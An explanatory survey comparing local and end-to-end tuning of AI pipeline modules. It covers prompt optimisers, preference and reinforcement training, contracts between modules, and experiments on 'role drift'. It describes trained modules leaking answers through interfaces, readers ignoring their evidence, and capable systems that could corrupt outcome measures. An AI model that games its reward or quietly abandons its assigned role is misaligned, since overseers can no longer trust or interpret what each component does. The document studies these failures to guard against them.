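# Tuning the modules of an AI pipeline against local specifications instead of final results

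## Two ways to tune a pipeline of AI modules

Many AI systems are pipelines, or compound systems, which consist of several modules that pass outputs to one another. A system that answers questions about a company's documents, for example, usually has one module that searches the documents and another that writes an answer from the results. Each module has an assigned job and can be a language model with a prompt that describes its role, a search engine, a classifier or an image generator.

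After building a pipeline, developers continue to tune it by retraining a module's weights, rewording its prompt or adjusting its settings. In end-to-end tuning, they score the pipeline's final result and keep any change that raises the score. In local tuning, they write down what each module should produce and keep a change only if it helps the module do this better. Recent research on language-model pipelines mostly uses end-to-end tuning. The case for local tuning comes largely from AI safety researchers, who worry that modules tuned for the final result stop doing the jobs their names suggest.

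### The parts of a pipeline

Take a pipeline with three modules that answers questions from Wikipedia. Suppose a user asks where the game Angry Birds first launched. The designer has a job in mind for each module:

| Module | Receives | Passes on | Local specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query writer | The question | A search query | The query asks for the fact that the question needs |
| Retriever | The query | A few passages | The passages are the ones most relevant to the query |
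| Reader | The question and the passages | The answer | The answer follows from the passages |

An interface is what one module passes to the next, together with what the designer intends it to mean. The definition includes the intended meaning because the same text can serve more than one purpose. For example, "Angry Birds New Zealand release" works as a search query, but it also contains a guess at the answer, which the designer wanted to come from the retrieved passages.

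A local specification states what a module should output for a given input, in a form that someone can check without seeing the pipeline's final result. For example, a person who sees only the question and the query can judge whether the query asks for a place. An outcome metric is a score computed only from the final result. Common ones for question answering are exact match, which requires the answer to be identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

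In symbols, module $k$ receives an input $x_k$ and returns an output $y_k$ under a configuration $v_k$, which stands for its weights, prompt and settings. The final reward $R$ is the value of the outcome metric. With $K$ modules, end-to-end tuning looks for

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K} \mathbb{E}[R],$$

while local tuning solves a separate problem for each module, with a score $s_k$ that measures how well the output meets the specification:

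$$\max_{v_k} \mathbb{E}[s_k(x_k, y_k)].$$

The query writer's configuration $v_1$ affects $R$ only through what the retriever and the reader do with the query, so the best query writer under end-to-end tuning is the one that suits this retriever and reader. The local score $s_1$ depends only on the question and the query, so a query gets the same score regardless of what the reader later does with it.

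In practice, developers often mix the two methods. A developer might train three query writers against a local specification and then install the one that gives the highest final accuracy. That choice is a form of outcome pressure, which is any influence of the outcome metric on how developers change or choose a module.

### How end-to-end tuning works today

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which uses calculus to trace an error at the output back to every weight. This does not work when modules exchange text, because a sentence has no derivative. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* that people's preferences about a whole system do not split neatly into preferences about its components. Researchers have got around both obstacles by searching over prompts, by training on preferences between whole runs, and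 by reinforcement learning.

Prompt search against a final metric goes back to *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), a programming framework in which the developer declares each module with a short signature such as "context, question -> search_query". The developer supplies the program, some training inputs and a metric. The simplest optimiser runs the whole program on the training inputs, discards the runs whose final answers fail the metric, and adds each module's inputs and outputs from the remaining runs to that module's prompt as worked examples. Further search can then select among sets of examples. Nobody has to label good queries, because a query is chosen as an example when its run ends in a correct answer.

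Khattab and colleagues tested a program that writes a query, retrieves passages, repeats both steps and then answers. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, GPT-3.5 gave the exact reference answer to 31.2% of test questions with randomly chosen examples in its prompt and to 39.6% with examples selected by the optimiser. In a one-step program for school mathematics from the same work, the optimised prompts let the model reason in its answer field before giving the answer. The metric did not penalise this because it extracted only the final number. Accuracy on the development set rose from 24.0% without optimisation to 64.7% after two rounds. The reasoning was plainly useful, and there was no second module that the change could confuse, but the field now contained reasoning although it was labelled only as an answer.

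Later optimisers also learn from failures. *ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimises the prompts of all steps for the highest total score on the final output. In its worked example, a question about Angry Birds, the pipeline answered "iOS and Maemo devices" where the reference answer was "New Zealand". A language model first describes, from successful runs, how the query writer's output contributes to the answer. Further calls then explain the final error and assign part of it to the query writer, whose queries left open whether "where" meant a device or a country. They also write the query it should have produced: "In which country was the Angry Birds game first released". Many such corrections form a training set for the query writer's prompt. An ordinary prompt optimiser proposes several new prompts for each step, and a search keeps the combination that scores best.

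This procedure resembles local tuning because the query writer gets its own examples and its own optimiser. But the examples come from the final error, and the model that wrote the correction was given the reference answer. The corrected query happens to meet the local specification too, but a query containing "New Zealand" might have repaired the final answer just as well. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Zhao and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.69 on HotpotQA, against 0.63 for GEPA, an earlier optimiser that rewrites prompts in response to failures. Without the search over combinations, accuracy fell to 0.62, which suggests that individually improved prompts do not always work well together.

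*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole job to a coding agent, Claude Code. The agent runs the pipeline, reads the intermediate outputs, works out where failures begin and proposes a change. It tries prompt edits first. If these stop helping, it may change settings or the pipeline's structure, where the developer permits this. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, it lengthened a chain of three retrieval steps to four or five. FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks and three models, by 14.1 percentage points on average. Much of that margin comes from two benchmarks where FAPO restructured the pipeline, which GEPA could not do. FAPO won 9 of the 12 comparisons in which both only edited prompts. A second agent reviews each proposal for breaches of the developer's rules, leaked data and tampering with the scorer. Its standard checks do not include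 whether each module still does its assigned job, although a developer could write such a rule.

Preference training changes weights instead of prompts. Its usual form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes pairs of outputs of which people prefer one, and makes the preferred output more probable and the rejected one less so, relative to the model before training. Wang and colleagues extend DPO to whole pipelines with a method called SysDPO. They draw the pipeline as a graph, so that the probability of a complete run $s$, including its intermediate outputs, is a product with one factor per module. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

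$$\log p_v(s \mid x) = \sum_k \log p_{v_k}(y_k \mid x_k).$$

Training can then adjust each term separately, with no need to differentiate through text. For a pair of runs in which people preferred the final answer of $s^w$ to that of $s^l$, the loss is

$$L(v) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_v(s^w \mid x)}{p_{\bar v}(s^w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_v(s^l \mid x)}{p_{\bar v}(s^l \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

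where $\bar v$ is the reference configuration, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. A query in a preferred run becomes more probable even if it was a poor query and the reader rescued the answer. A second variant handles datasets that record only final answers, by sampling a few likely intermediate outputs during training. Wang and colleagues tried the first variant on a language model that writes captions for an image generator, with the task of producing three pictures in which some quality, such as coldness, steadily increases. The share of sequences in the correct order rose from 32% to 73%. Training only the language model gave 65%, and training only the image generator 38%.

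Reinforcement learning needs no pairs. It runs the pipeline, computes a reward and makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a query writer, a selector that picks useful passages, and an answer generator, with a fixed retriever between the first two. All three trained modules receive the F1 score of the final answer as their reward, minus small penalties. The query writer loses 0.5 if it produces more than four sub-questions, and the selector loses 1 if it repeats a document number or breaks the format. These penalties concern only the form of an output, so the quality of a sub-question affects the reward only through the final answer.

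Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the underlying model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on examples of each module's task. Reinforcement learning then raised F1 from 44.69 to 48.29 on HotpotQA and from 46.71 to 48.59 on AmbigQA, a benchmark of simpler questions. Some of this gain may come from the additional round of training rather than from the shared reward.

Papers from 2026 still use the same design. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026), a reranker, which orders and selects documents, and a generator train together on one reward for the final response. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), query, evidence and answer modules share the reward $R = \alpha R_{\text{task}} - \lambda H$, where $H$ is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the risk that the answer contains invented content. The $H$ term adds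 information about the answer to the reward, but the query module still receives no separate evaluation of its query.

### Supervising process or outcomes

The argument for the local alternative predates most of these optimisers. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation then building the AI research assistant Elicit, published an essay under the slogan "supervise process, not outcomes". They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based systems, in which people can understand how the task divides into steps and supervise the steps directly, to outcome-based systems, which developers optimise as a whole on final results. Ought claimed little novelty and credited most of the new thinking to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

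Ought used question answering as one of its examples. An outcome-based version trains a single network to go from questions to answers, and may optimise retrieval along with it. A process-based version trains separate networks to write queries, extract relevant text and summarise, each on human demonstrations or feedback for that step. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, falls in between because its steps are recognisable but it learns query strategies that lead to highly rated final answers.

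Dividing a system into named parts does not by itself make it process-based. Ought illustrates this with MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi at expert level without being given the rules. One of its networks turns observations into an internal state, another predicts the next state after a move, and another estimates the value of a state and proposes moves. Training optimised all of them together for reward and mutual consistency, so the internal states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a position, even though the second network looks like a model of how the game works. Similarly, the label "query writer" shows where a module sits in the pipeline, but establishing what the module does there takes further evidence.

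Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervision of process. First, some tasks have no usable outcomes. For example, nobody can train a forecaster of a policy's effects over thirty years by waiting for thousands of results. If the work divides into short steps that people can judge, developers can train on the steps instead. The argument depends mainly on that condition, and Ought calls such a division the fundamental problem to solve. Second, systems can game outcome measures. These measures capture whether results seem good, and a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to produce good results. Local scores can have gaps too, but a module tuned only on $s_k$ gains nothing by influencing later stages of the pipeline.

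Ought also places Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's model of advanced AI, between the two ends. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that highly capable AI could consist of many systems that each perform a task, without needing a single agent that pursues broad goals. A summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Ought places the model in the middle because the services have clear roles on a large scale, but each is individually outcome-based.

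Drexler's text supports that reading. One section is titled "End-to-end reinforcement learning is compatible with the AI-services model", and Drexler says in a subsection that developers best build broad capabilities by composing well-focused competencies. Drexler even counts strong optimisation as a safeguard, since pressure to perform a bounded task well can suppress wasteful activity outside the task. How a pipeline can be tuned under this model then depends largely on where one service ends and the next begins. If the retriever is a service, training it on the relevance of its passages is local tuning, however opaque its inner workings are. If the whole question-answering pipeline is one service, the AI-services model allows all three modules to be tuned on the final answer.

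Ought claimed that end-to-end training can nearly always improve a system on any single metric, but that it soon leaves the components impossible to interpret in isolation. Experiments have since begun to measure both effects. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026), for instance, uses the term "role drift" for a module's departure from its assigned job during training while the final score holds or improves. Anyone who builds a pipeline then has to ask whether local tuning stops modules from using the interfaces between them in ways the designer did not intend, and how much, if at all, it reduces performance.

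## How a module is tuned against its own specification

To tune a module locally, the developer first writes a specification that states the conditions its input will meet and what it must return. The developer then chooses a source of scores and changes the module's weights or prompt until the scores are high enough. The new version must also pass an acceptance test on inputs that weren't used in tuning. Finally, the developer freezes the interface so that people working on neighbouring modules can rely on its format and meaning.

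### Writing the specification

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) presents a method for specifying AI agents in companies, and its template also fits a module in a pipeline. The template has five parts: the context that must be in place before work starts, the inputs the module handles, the outcomes that count as acceptable, a procedure for grading a run, and limits on what the module may do. It defines a class of acceptable outcomes rather than a single correct string, and that class can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person.

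An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption $A$ about what a component receives with a guarantee $G$ about what it does whenever $A$ holds. Whether a condition goes in $A$ or $G$ affects what the component must do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) treats what the environment must supply as an assumption, but puts an event such as a refund request in the guarantee, because the agent must respond to it. Missing evidence is a similar case for the reader module in a question-answering pipeline. If the contract assumes that the passages contain the answer, it requires nothing of the reader when the answer is missing, so the reader could invent one without violating the contract. It is safer to drop that assumption and have the guarantee specify what the reader does when evidence is missing.

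For the question of where the game Angry Birds first launched, the three contracts could look like this:

| Module | May assume | Must return | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query writer | A factual question in English | A query that asks for what the question needs and contains no candidate answer | "In which country was the Angry Birds game first released" | "Angry Birds New Zealand release" |
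| Retriever | A query that asks for one fact | Three unaltered Wikipedia passages, one of which states the fact if any passage in the collection does | Three passages, one of which names the country of the first release | Three passages about the Angry Birds films |
| Reader | The question and three Wikipedia passages, which may lack the answer | An answer that the passages support, or "not in the passages" if they support none | "New Zealand", when a passage names it as the first country | "New Zealand", when the passages list only the devices on which the game first ran |

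The failing query might well find the right passage, but its guess steers the search towards passages that mention New Zealand, so they no longer provide an independent check on the answer. The retriever is judged against the query it received. If that query was about the films, three passages about the films would be a correct response, and the fault would lie with the query writer.

The two reader outputs consist of the same words, and exact match gives both full marks, but the second fails the contract because nothing in the passages supports it. *IRB* (2026), a method for building factuality benchmarks, found that when retrieval returns the wrong passages, models that know the correct answer tend to use their own knowledge instead. A designer might tolerate this for trivia. But if the passages come from a company's current price list, an answer from memory may be out of date, and a user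 who looks for it in the source won't find it. Conversely, a reader that correctly replies "not in the passages" meets the contract, although the user still has no answer.

### Where the score comes from

One source of scores is human demonstration, which Ought proposed for separately trained query and summary networks. People write queries for a sample of questions, and training makes the module's queries more like theirs. The main weakness of this method has long been documented in self-driving research. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., 2020) describes how a model that has only seen people drive near the centre of the lane has not learned how to recover once its own steering has taken it to the edge. A query writer that searches only once mostly avoids this problem, since its input is always a user's question. But if it searches again after reading the first results,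 a poor first query can produce results that no human demonstrator had to deal with. Driving researchers respond by letting the model act and asking an expert what to do from there. The equivalent here would be to let the module write the first query and have a person write the second.

Some datasets label intermediate answers. HotpotQA, for example, marks the paragraphs that contain the supporting facts, so a developer can score a retriever without running a reader. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, demonstrates this on six questions, each with ten candidate paragraphs, two of which contain the supporting facts. A retriever based on the BM25 ranking formula placed nine of the twelve supporting paragraphs in its top three, and one based on the older TF-IDF formula placed seven. With either retriever, the same small reader matched the reference answer on two of the six questions. Six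 questions are too few to rank the retrievers, but their local scores differed even though the number of correct answers was the same. Labels can also be incomplete, in which case an unlabelled paragraph that states the same fact counts as a miss. The developer must still choose whether to train the reader on the labelled paragraphs or on those the retriever finds.

Automatic checks use few resources and are repeatable. A program can test whether a query contains a name that is missing from the question, or whether a sentence the reader quotes appears in a passage. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades such rules by how strongly a program enforces them. A prompt-only rule is just an instruction to the model. For a code-checked rule, the program tests the output and rejects or repairs violations. A capability-bound rule is one the module has no means of breaking.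 For instance, a retriever that can only return document numbers cannot alter a passage.

Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model, and compared the checks in the code with the constraints that each job seemed to need. About 82% of the places had checks both before and after the call, but 63% of the needed constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of the places met all of theirs. For example, the coding agent Codewhale runs a model's reply as Python if it contains a certain kind of code block, without checking whether anyone approved running it. Language-model agents listed the needed constraints without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked the lists, so the percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. The sample excludes question-answering systems that only produce text.

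It is hard to write a program that checks whether an answer follows from the passages, so a person or a language model has to judge it. A model judge can share the weaknesses of the module it grades. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) used a model to judge how much of an answer survives when a pipeline rewrites retrieved text, and warns that the judge shares some of the reader models' sensitivities. If the rewriting moves a fact from prose into a list, the judge may miss it and mark it as lost.

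Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks through two agents in sequence to measure how often shared weaknesses lead to shared failures. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association, but using one from a different company made no further detectable difference. The second agent continued the first one's work rather than grading it, so the result applies to judges only by analogy, but it is still a good reason to run the judge on a different model from the module.

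It may also help if the judge writes down what a good query must ask before it reads the query. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) cites a study of software tests written by language models, in which the tests caught 25% of faults when the model wrote them alongside the code and 14% when it wrote them afterwards. Either way, the judge should not see the reference answer to the user's question. A judge given the answer can favour queries that lead to it, which makes the local score depend on the outcome metric again.

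### Training, testing and freezing

Once a module has a score, the developer can tune it with the same tools as in end-to-end tuning, such as prompt search or reinforcement learning, using the local score $s_k$ instead of the final reward $R$. By the definitions used here, tuning one module at a time is still end-to-end if the whole pipeline's performance determines which changes are kept. In *IMPROVE* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, language-model agents change one component of an image-classification pipeline at a time, but the system keeps a change only if the whole pipeline performs better.

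The acceptance test needs inputs that were not used in training and a pass mark set beforehand. Suppose the contract requires success on 95% of inputs and the developer wants to rule out a true rate of 85% or lower, with a 5% risk of error. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that a standard fixed-size test needs 184 runs. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needs about 58 on average. Both figures depend on a stopping rule chosen in advance, so they do not hold if the developer watches the score and stops when it looks good. A pass applies only to the mix of tasks, model version and pipeline layout that were tested. If the provider updates the underlying model, the developer has to test the module again.

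Freezing the interface lets a developer replace one module without retesting the rest. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) treats agents that satisfy the same contracts as functionally equivalent under those contracts, even if they differ in cost and in how often they succeed. However, later modules can use only the information the designer thought to pass on. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street the car should slow down because a child may follow the ball, but on a motorway sudden braking may be the greater danger. The planning module can make that distinction only if the perception engineers included balls among the objects their module reports.

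### When good modules make a good pipeline

Two contracts fit together if every output that one module's guarantee allows also satisfies the next module's assumption ($G_k \Rightarrow A_{k+1}$). The contracts in the table above do not quite meet this condition. The question "Which is older, the company behind Angry Birds or the company behind Tetris?" requires two facts, and the query writer may send a single query for both, but the retriever's contract covers only queries for one fact. The designer could require the query writer to send one query per fact, or extend the retriever's contract to cover queries for both.

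*R3-RAG* (2025), which presents a method for training models to retrieve and reason in steps, reports what looks like this mismatch. The systems it used for comparison often did better with the weaker retrievers BM25 and E5 than with the stronger BGE. Their queries typically bundled several facts and relied on one search to return everything, which may partly explain the result.

Suppose now that the contracts do fit, and that each of the three modules breaks its contract on at most 5% of runs. The failures can then affect at most 15% of runs in total, which mathematicians call the union bound:

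$$P(\text{all three modules meet their contracts}) \ge 1 - 3 \times 0.05 = 0.85.$$

If each module fails on exactly 5% of runs and the failures are independent, the probability that all three modules succeed is $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$. If all the failures fall on the same runs, it is 0.95. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, which therefore helps a chain in which every module has to succeed but hurts a design in which one module is supposed to catch another's mistakes. The length of the chain is a bigger problem. With twenty modules that each succeed on 95% of runs, the union bound gives a lower bound of zero on the probability that all succeed, and even if failures are independent, that probability is only about 36%.

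These figures measure how often the modules meet their contracts, not how often the user gets a correct answer. If Wikipedia is wrong about Angry Birds, three modules that all meet their contracts will pass the error on to the user. The designer has to check separately that the modules' guarantees together achieve the pipeline's purpose.

There is also a gap between a module's success rate on a test bench and its rate in the running pipeline. A developer who tests the retriever on good queries learns how often it succeeds given that the query writer has done its job. Such conditional rates can be multiplied without assuming independence. Writing $E_k$ for the event that module $k$ meets its contract,

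$$P(E_1, E_2, E_3) = P(E_1)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1)\,P(E_3 \mid E_1, E_2) \ge 0.95^3$$

if each factor is at least 0.95. But the factors must refer to the inputs that really arrive. If the test queries were easier than the ones the query writer sends, the retriever's measured rate is too high and the product overstates the pipeline's reliability.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) close this gap in theory by requiring the success rate to hold for every permitted input. Their modules learn by reinforcement learning, and each has a set of entry conditions, a set of exit conditions, a time limit and a minimum probability of reaching an exit condition from any entry condition. They prove that if every module meets its minimum, the whole system succeeds at least as often as a simple model built from those probabilities predicts.

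One test of the approach used a simulated labyrinth in which each module learned to cross one room and each action had a 10% chance of going wrong. The system had to reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95. An optimiser translated this target into a minimum success rate for each module and chose the shortest route, which led past lava. One module on that route needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 in a test of 300 runs after using up its training budget. The optimiser then planned a detour through five other modules with success rates of about 0.99 each, which multiply to just above 0.95. Each module was rewarded only for reaching its own exit, while the overall goal influenced which modules were trained and how reliable they had to be.

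The labyrinth system met its target in under two million training steps, while a single agent trained on the whole task needed about thirty million. Neary and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the designer gave the modular system the entry and exit conditions.

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, extend the idea to teams whose members have different abilities, where any agent that meets a contract can take over from another. In one task, agents that move like a king, a knight and a rook must press plates to open gates. On the first route, the king pressed the opening plate in only about 1% of trials, so the algorithm switched to another route and later reassigned two of its plates to the knight. On three benchmark tasks, the teams succeeded in every final evaluation, and comparable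 methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long in the training loop. However, the theory requires a success rate for the worst permitted input, which the sampled runs in both studies do not establish.

Contracts between language models are harder to test. A program can check whether an agent is at an exit, but it cannot list every query that asks for the information a question requires. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of contracts for agents such as a care robot that takes instructions in plain language. One layer checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules, another checks whether the surroundings are suitable, and the last controls the movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, and the probabilities combine by the chain rule above. The paper includes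 no experiment and leaves open how to estimate the probabilities from runs that are not independent.

### When a better module makes a worse pipeline

A module can improve on its own test and still make the pipeline worse, because a later module does worse even after being retrained on the new outputs. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this a self-defeating improvement in *Fixes That Fail*.

They demonstrated it on a system of the kind found in self-driving cars, using the KITTI driving dataset. The first module receives images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, the amount by which each point shifts between the two images. A fixed formula converts disparity into distance, and separate detectors then look for cars and pedestrians in the resulting cloud of points. The original disparity module had trained to reduce errors in distance. The new version trained to reduce errors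 in disparity, which was also what the module's own test measured, and its test error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues then trained two types of detector on the outputs of each version. The scores are average precision for three-dimensional boxes, where higher is better:

| Detector | With the original module | With the improved module |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
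| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

For cars, the likely cause is a mismatch between the two scores. Disparity shrinks with distance, so for a faraway car a tiny error in disparity means a large error in distance. The new version lost accuracy on distant points as it improved on near ones, and most cars in the data are far away. Tampuu and colleagues describe a related problem with object detectors in driving systems, where the usual score weights all objects equally although nearby moving ones matter most.

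The pedestrian result needs a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the improved module was more accurate. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose points had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the improved module scored higher than the old one with both detectors, by 34.20 to 30.53 with Point-RCNN and by 46.14 to 44.10 with Frustum PointNet. The Point-RCNN score, however, only returned to about its level before the module and the training data were changed.

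Wu and colleagues separate such causes with a decomposition of the later module's expected loss $\ell$. Let $v$ be the earlier module and $w$ the later one, and let $w^*$ be the best possible solution to the later task. Let $w^\dagger$ be the best later module for the outputs of this particular $v$, and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}$ the best one of the type the developer is able to train. Then

$$\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^*) = \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger \circ v) - \ell(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

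Upstream error rises when the new outputs are less useful for the later task, as probably happened with cars. Approximation error rises when the later module is too simple to use the better outputs. Estimation error rises when that module has too little training data or unsuitable data. If there are two earlier modules, their mistakes may also have cancelled out, so correcting one exposes the other.

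Developers usually score a retriever on the relevance of each document, but the reader model works from the whole set. Ross (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, used questions about invented facts so that the reader model could not answer from memory. Adding duplicates or paraphrases of a relevant document did not significantly help, while a diverse set of documents improved the correctness of answers by 17% to 47%. A retriever could therefore meet a document-by-document specification by returning three copies of the same text. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a basic retriever led to better final results than a state-of-the-art one on PubHealth, a dataset of health claims, despite weaker retrieval scores.

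Other results suggest that these are exceptions, and that better local scores generally go with better final results. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) scored retrievers on how many of the needed pieces of information their results covered, and found that this score reliably predicted the quality of the final output, especially when retrieval and writing had matching objectives. The link could weaken in more complex or iterative pipelines. *IRB* found that reranking the search results consistently made answers more accurate.

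Repairs can also backfire in pipelines made entirely of language-model calls. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) studied a simulated retail-service agent with a query rewriter, a planner, a router and a response writer. The router caused the most failures, yet correcting its prompt made the agent perform worse. Correcting the query rewriter appeared to help, though the gain was not statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.086$). The difference between the two corrections was significant. This is weaker evidence for self-defeating improvement than the driving experiment, because correcting the router's prompt may not have made the router better at its own job.

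Many of these failures point to a requirement missing from a specification, which developers can add. For example, a retriever's contract can require three passages that each add something new, and a disparity module's test can give distant points more weight. But developers often discover the missing requirement only by looking at final results. If they then rewrite the contract and tune the module against it, final results still influence the module, but only through a written requirement that other people can read and challenge.

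## How training on final results changes what modules pass to each other

When developers train a pipeline end to end, they don't have to write requirements for the messages between its modules. Any wording that makes a correct final answer more likely becomes more common, including wording the designer never wanted. A small calculation shows how this happens and why it can be hard to notice at first.

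### A decomposer with two options

Take a pipeline in which a decomposer splits a hard question into sub-questions and a solver answers them. Suppose the decomposer has only two options. If it writes a plain sub-question, the pipeline gets the final answer right 30% of the time. If it writes a sub-question that already contains the answer, the pipeline is right 90% of the time. Let $p$ be the probability that the decomposer includes the answer. The expected reward is then

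$$J = 0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.$$

A language model does not store $p$ directly. It computes a number $\theta$, called a logit, and converts it into a probability with the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, whose slope is $p(1-p)$. Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, changes $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(0.9 - 0.3).$$

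At $p = 0.14$ the gradient is $0.1204 \times 0.6 \approx 0.072$. At $p = 0.5$ it is $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$, about twice as large. Converting a change in $\theta$ into a change in $p$ multiplies it by $p(1-p)$ again, so $p$ rises about 4.3 times as fast at 0.5 as at 0.14. If training follows this gradient in small steps, $p$ takes slightly longer to rise from 0.14 to 0.30 than from 0.30 to 0.60.

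The factor $p(1-p)$ also matters in practice because training often compares several attempts at the same question, and a comparison shows which option scores better only if both occur. In a group of four attempts, both occur 88% of the time at $p = 0.5$, 45% at $p = 0.14$, and only 4% at $p = 0.01$. A developer who inspects the sub-questions early in training may therefore see little change and stop looking.

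The gradient is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so in this example $p$ keeps rising until nearly every sub-question contains the answer. The gradient's size depends on the gap between the two success rates. With a better solver that succeeds on 85% of plain sub-questions, the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.05, and the gradient is one-twelfth as large.

### Role drift in two small pipelines

Cao and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind for MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require a chain of several facts. The decomposer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and the solver was a half-billion-parameter version. They chose a weak solver because developers often pair a capable planner with a cheap model that carries out the steps, and because a wide ability gap increases the pressure on the decomposer to do the solver's work.

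The decomposer received the question and supporting passages. Its prompt called for two to four sub-questions, with a placeholder such as "#1" wherever a sub-question depended on an earlier answer. The prompt included "What is the population of Nepal?" as a bad example, because it names the country instead of using the placeholder.

Cao and colleagues then trained the pipeline for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, and rewarded only the final answer. Across three random seeds, average accuracy on 200 test questions rose from about 0.24 to 0.55. They also examined the decomposer with a role-fidelity probe, which tests whether a module still does its assigned job, independent of final accuracy. The share of sub-questions that contained the name of a correct answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60.

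One example asks which other county borders the county that contains Imperial. The decomposer should have asked for Imperial's county and then for the neighbours of "#1". Instead, two of its sub-questions named Pecos County, Texas, which it had found in the passages. This is leakage, which occurs when an interface carries information beyond its specified meaning and a later module uses it. Pecos County answers only the first step, so the solver still had to find the neighbouring county. If the probe counts such cases, as the example suggests, some of the sub-questions behind the 0.60 figure gave the solver only an intermediate result.

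Two further results help explain the gain in accuracy. Without the passages, accuracy fell to 0.05, so the decomposer was mostly taking answers from the passages rather than from memory. When Cao and colleagues added a penalty that kept the decomposer to its role, 86% of the gain disappeared.

The share of leaking sub-questions changed little at first, then tripled in a single epoch after epoch 4. The increase accelerates more gradually in the two-option example, so that example explains only part of the pattern. A real decomposer uses the same weights for every question, so learning to name an answer in one sub-question probably makes it more likely to do so in others.

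The direction of the weight changes fits this explanation. Cao and colleagues compared each epoch's change with the previous one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity rose from 0.23 to a peak of 0.55 around epochs 4 and 5, when leakage surged, and then declined. They conclude that the decomposer's weights had begun to change consistently in one direction and that this drove the leakage. The timing alone cannot establish the cause, since successive updates might also line up during any period of rapid learning.

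Their other pipeline answers yes/no questions from HotpotQA with a query writer, a fixed keyword retriever and a reader. The query writer and the reader both started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and were trained for three epochs on examples, then for ten epochs by reinforcement learning on the final answer, again with three seeds. The reader came to rely less on the passages it received, which is neglect of the interface rather than leakage.

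The main probe replaced a passage with one that implied the opposite answer. For example, when the question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, the new passage placed Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California, so a reader that follows its evidence should change its answer from "yes" to "no". On a test set of 176 questions, the reader's accuracy after these swaps fell steadily from 0.86 to near 0.506, the score expected of a reader that ignores the passages.

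Cao and colleagues report different figures for where that fall ended. They give 0.54 in the text and 0.589 in the main table, which is an average over the three seeds at epoch 9. In a separate comparison of training settings, they report 0.75 for the reader trained only on final answers. All three figures are below 0.86, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

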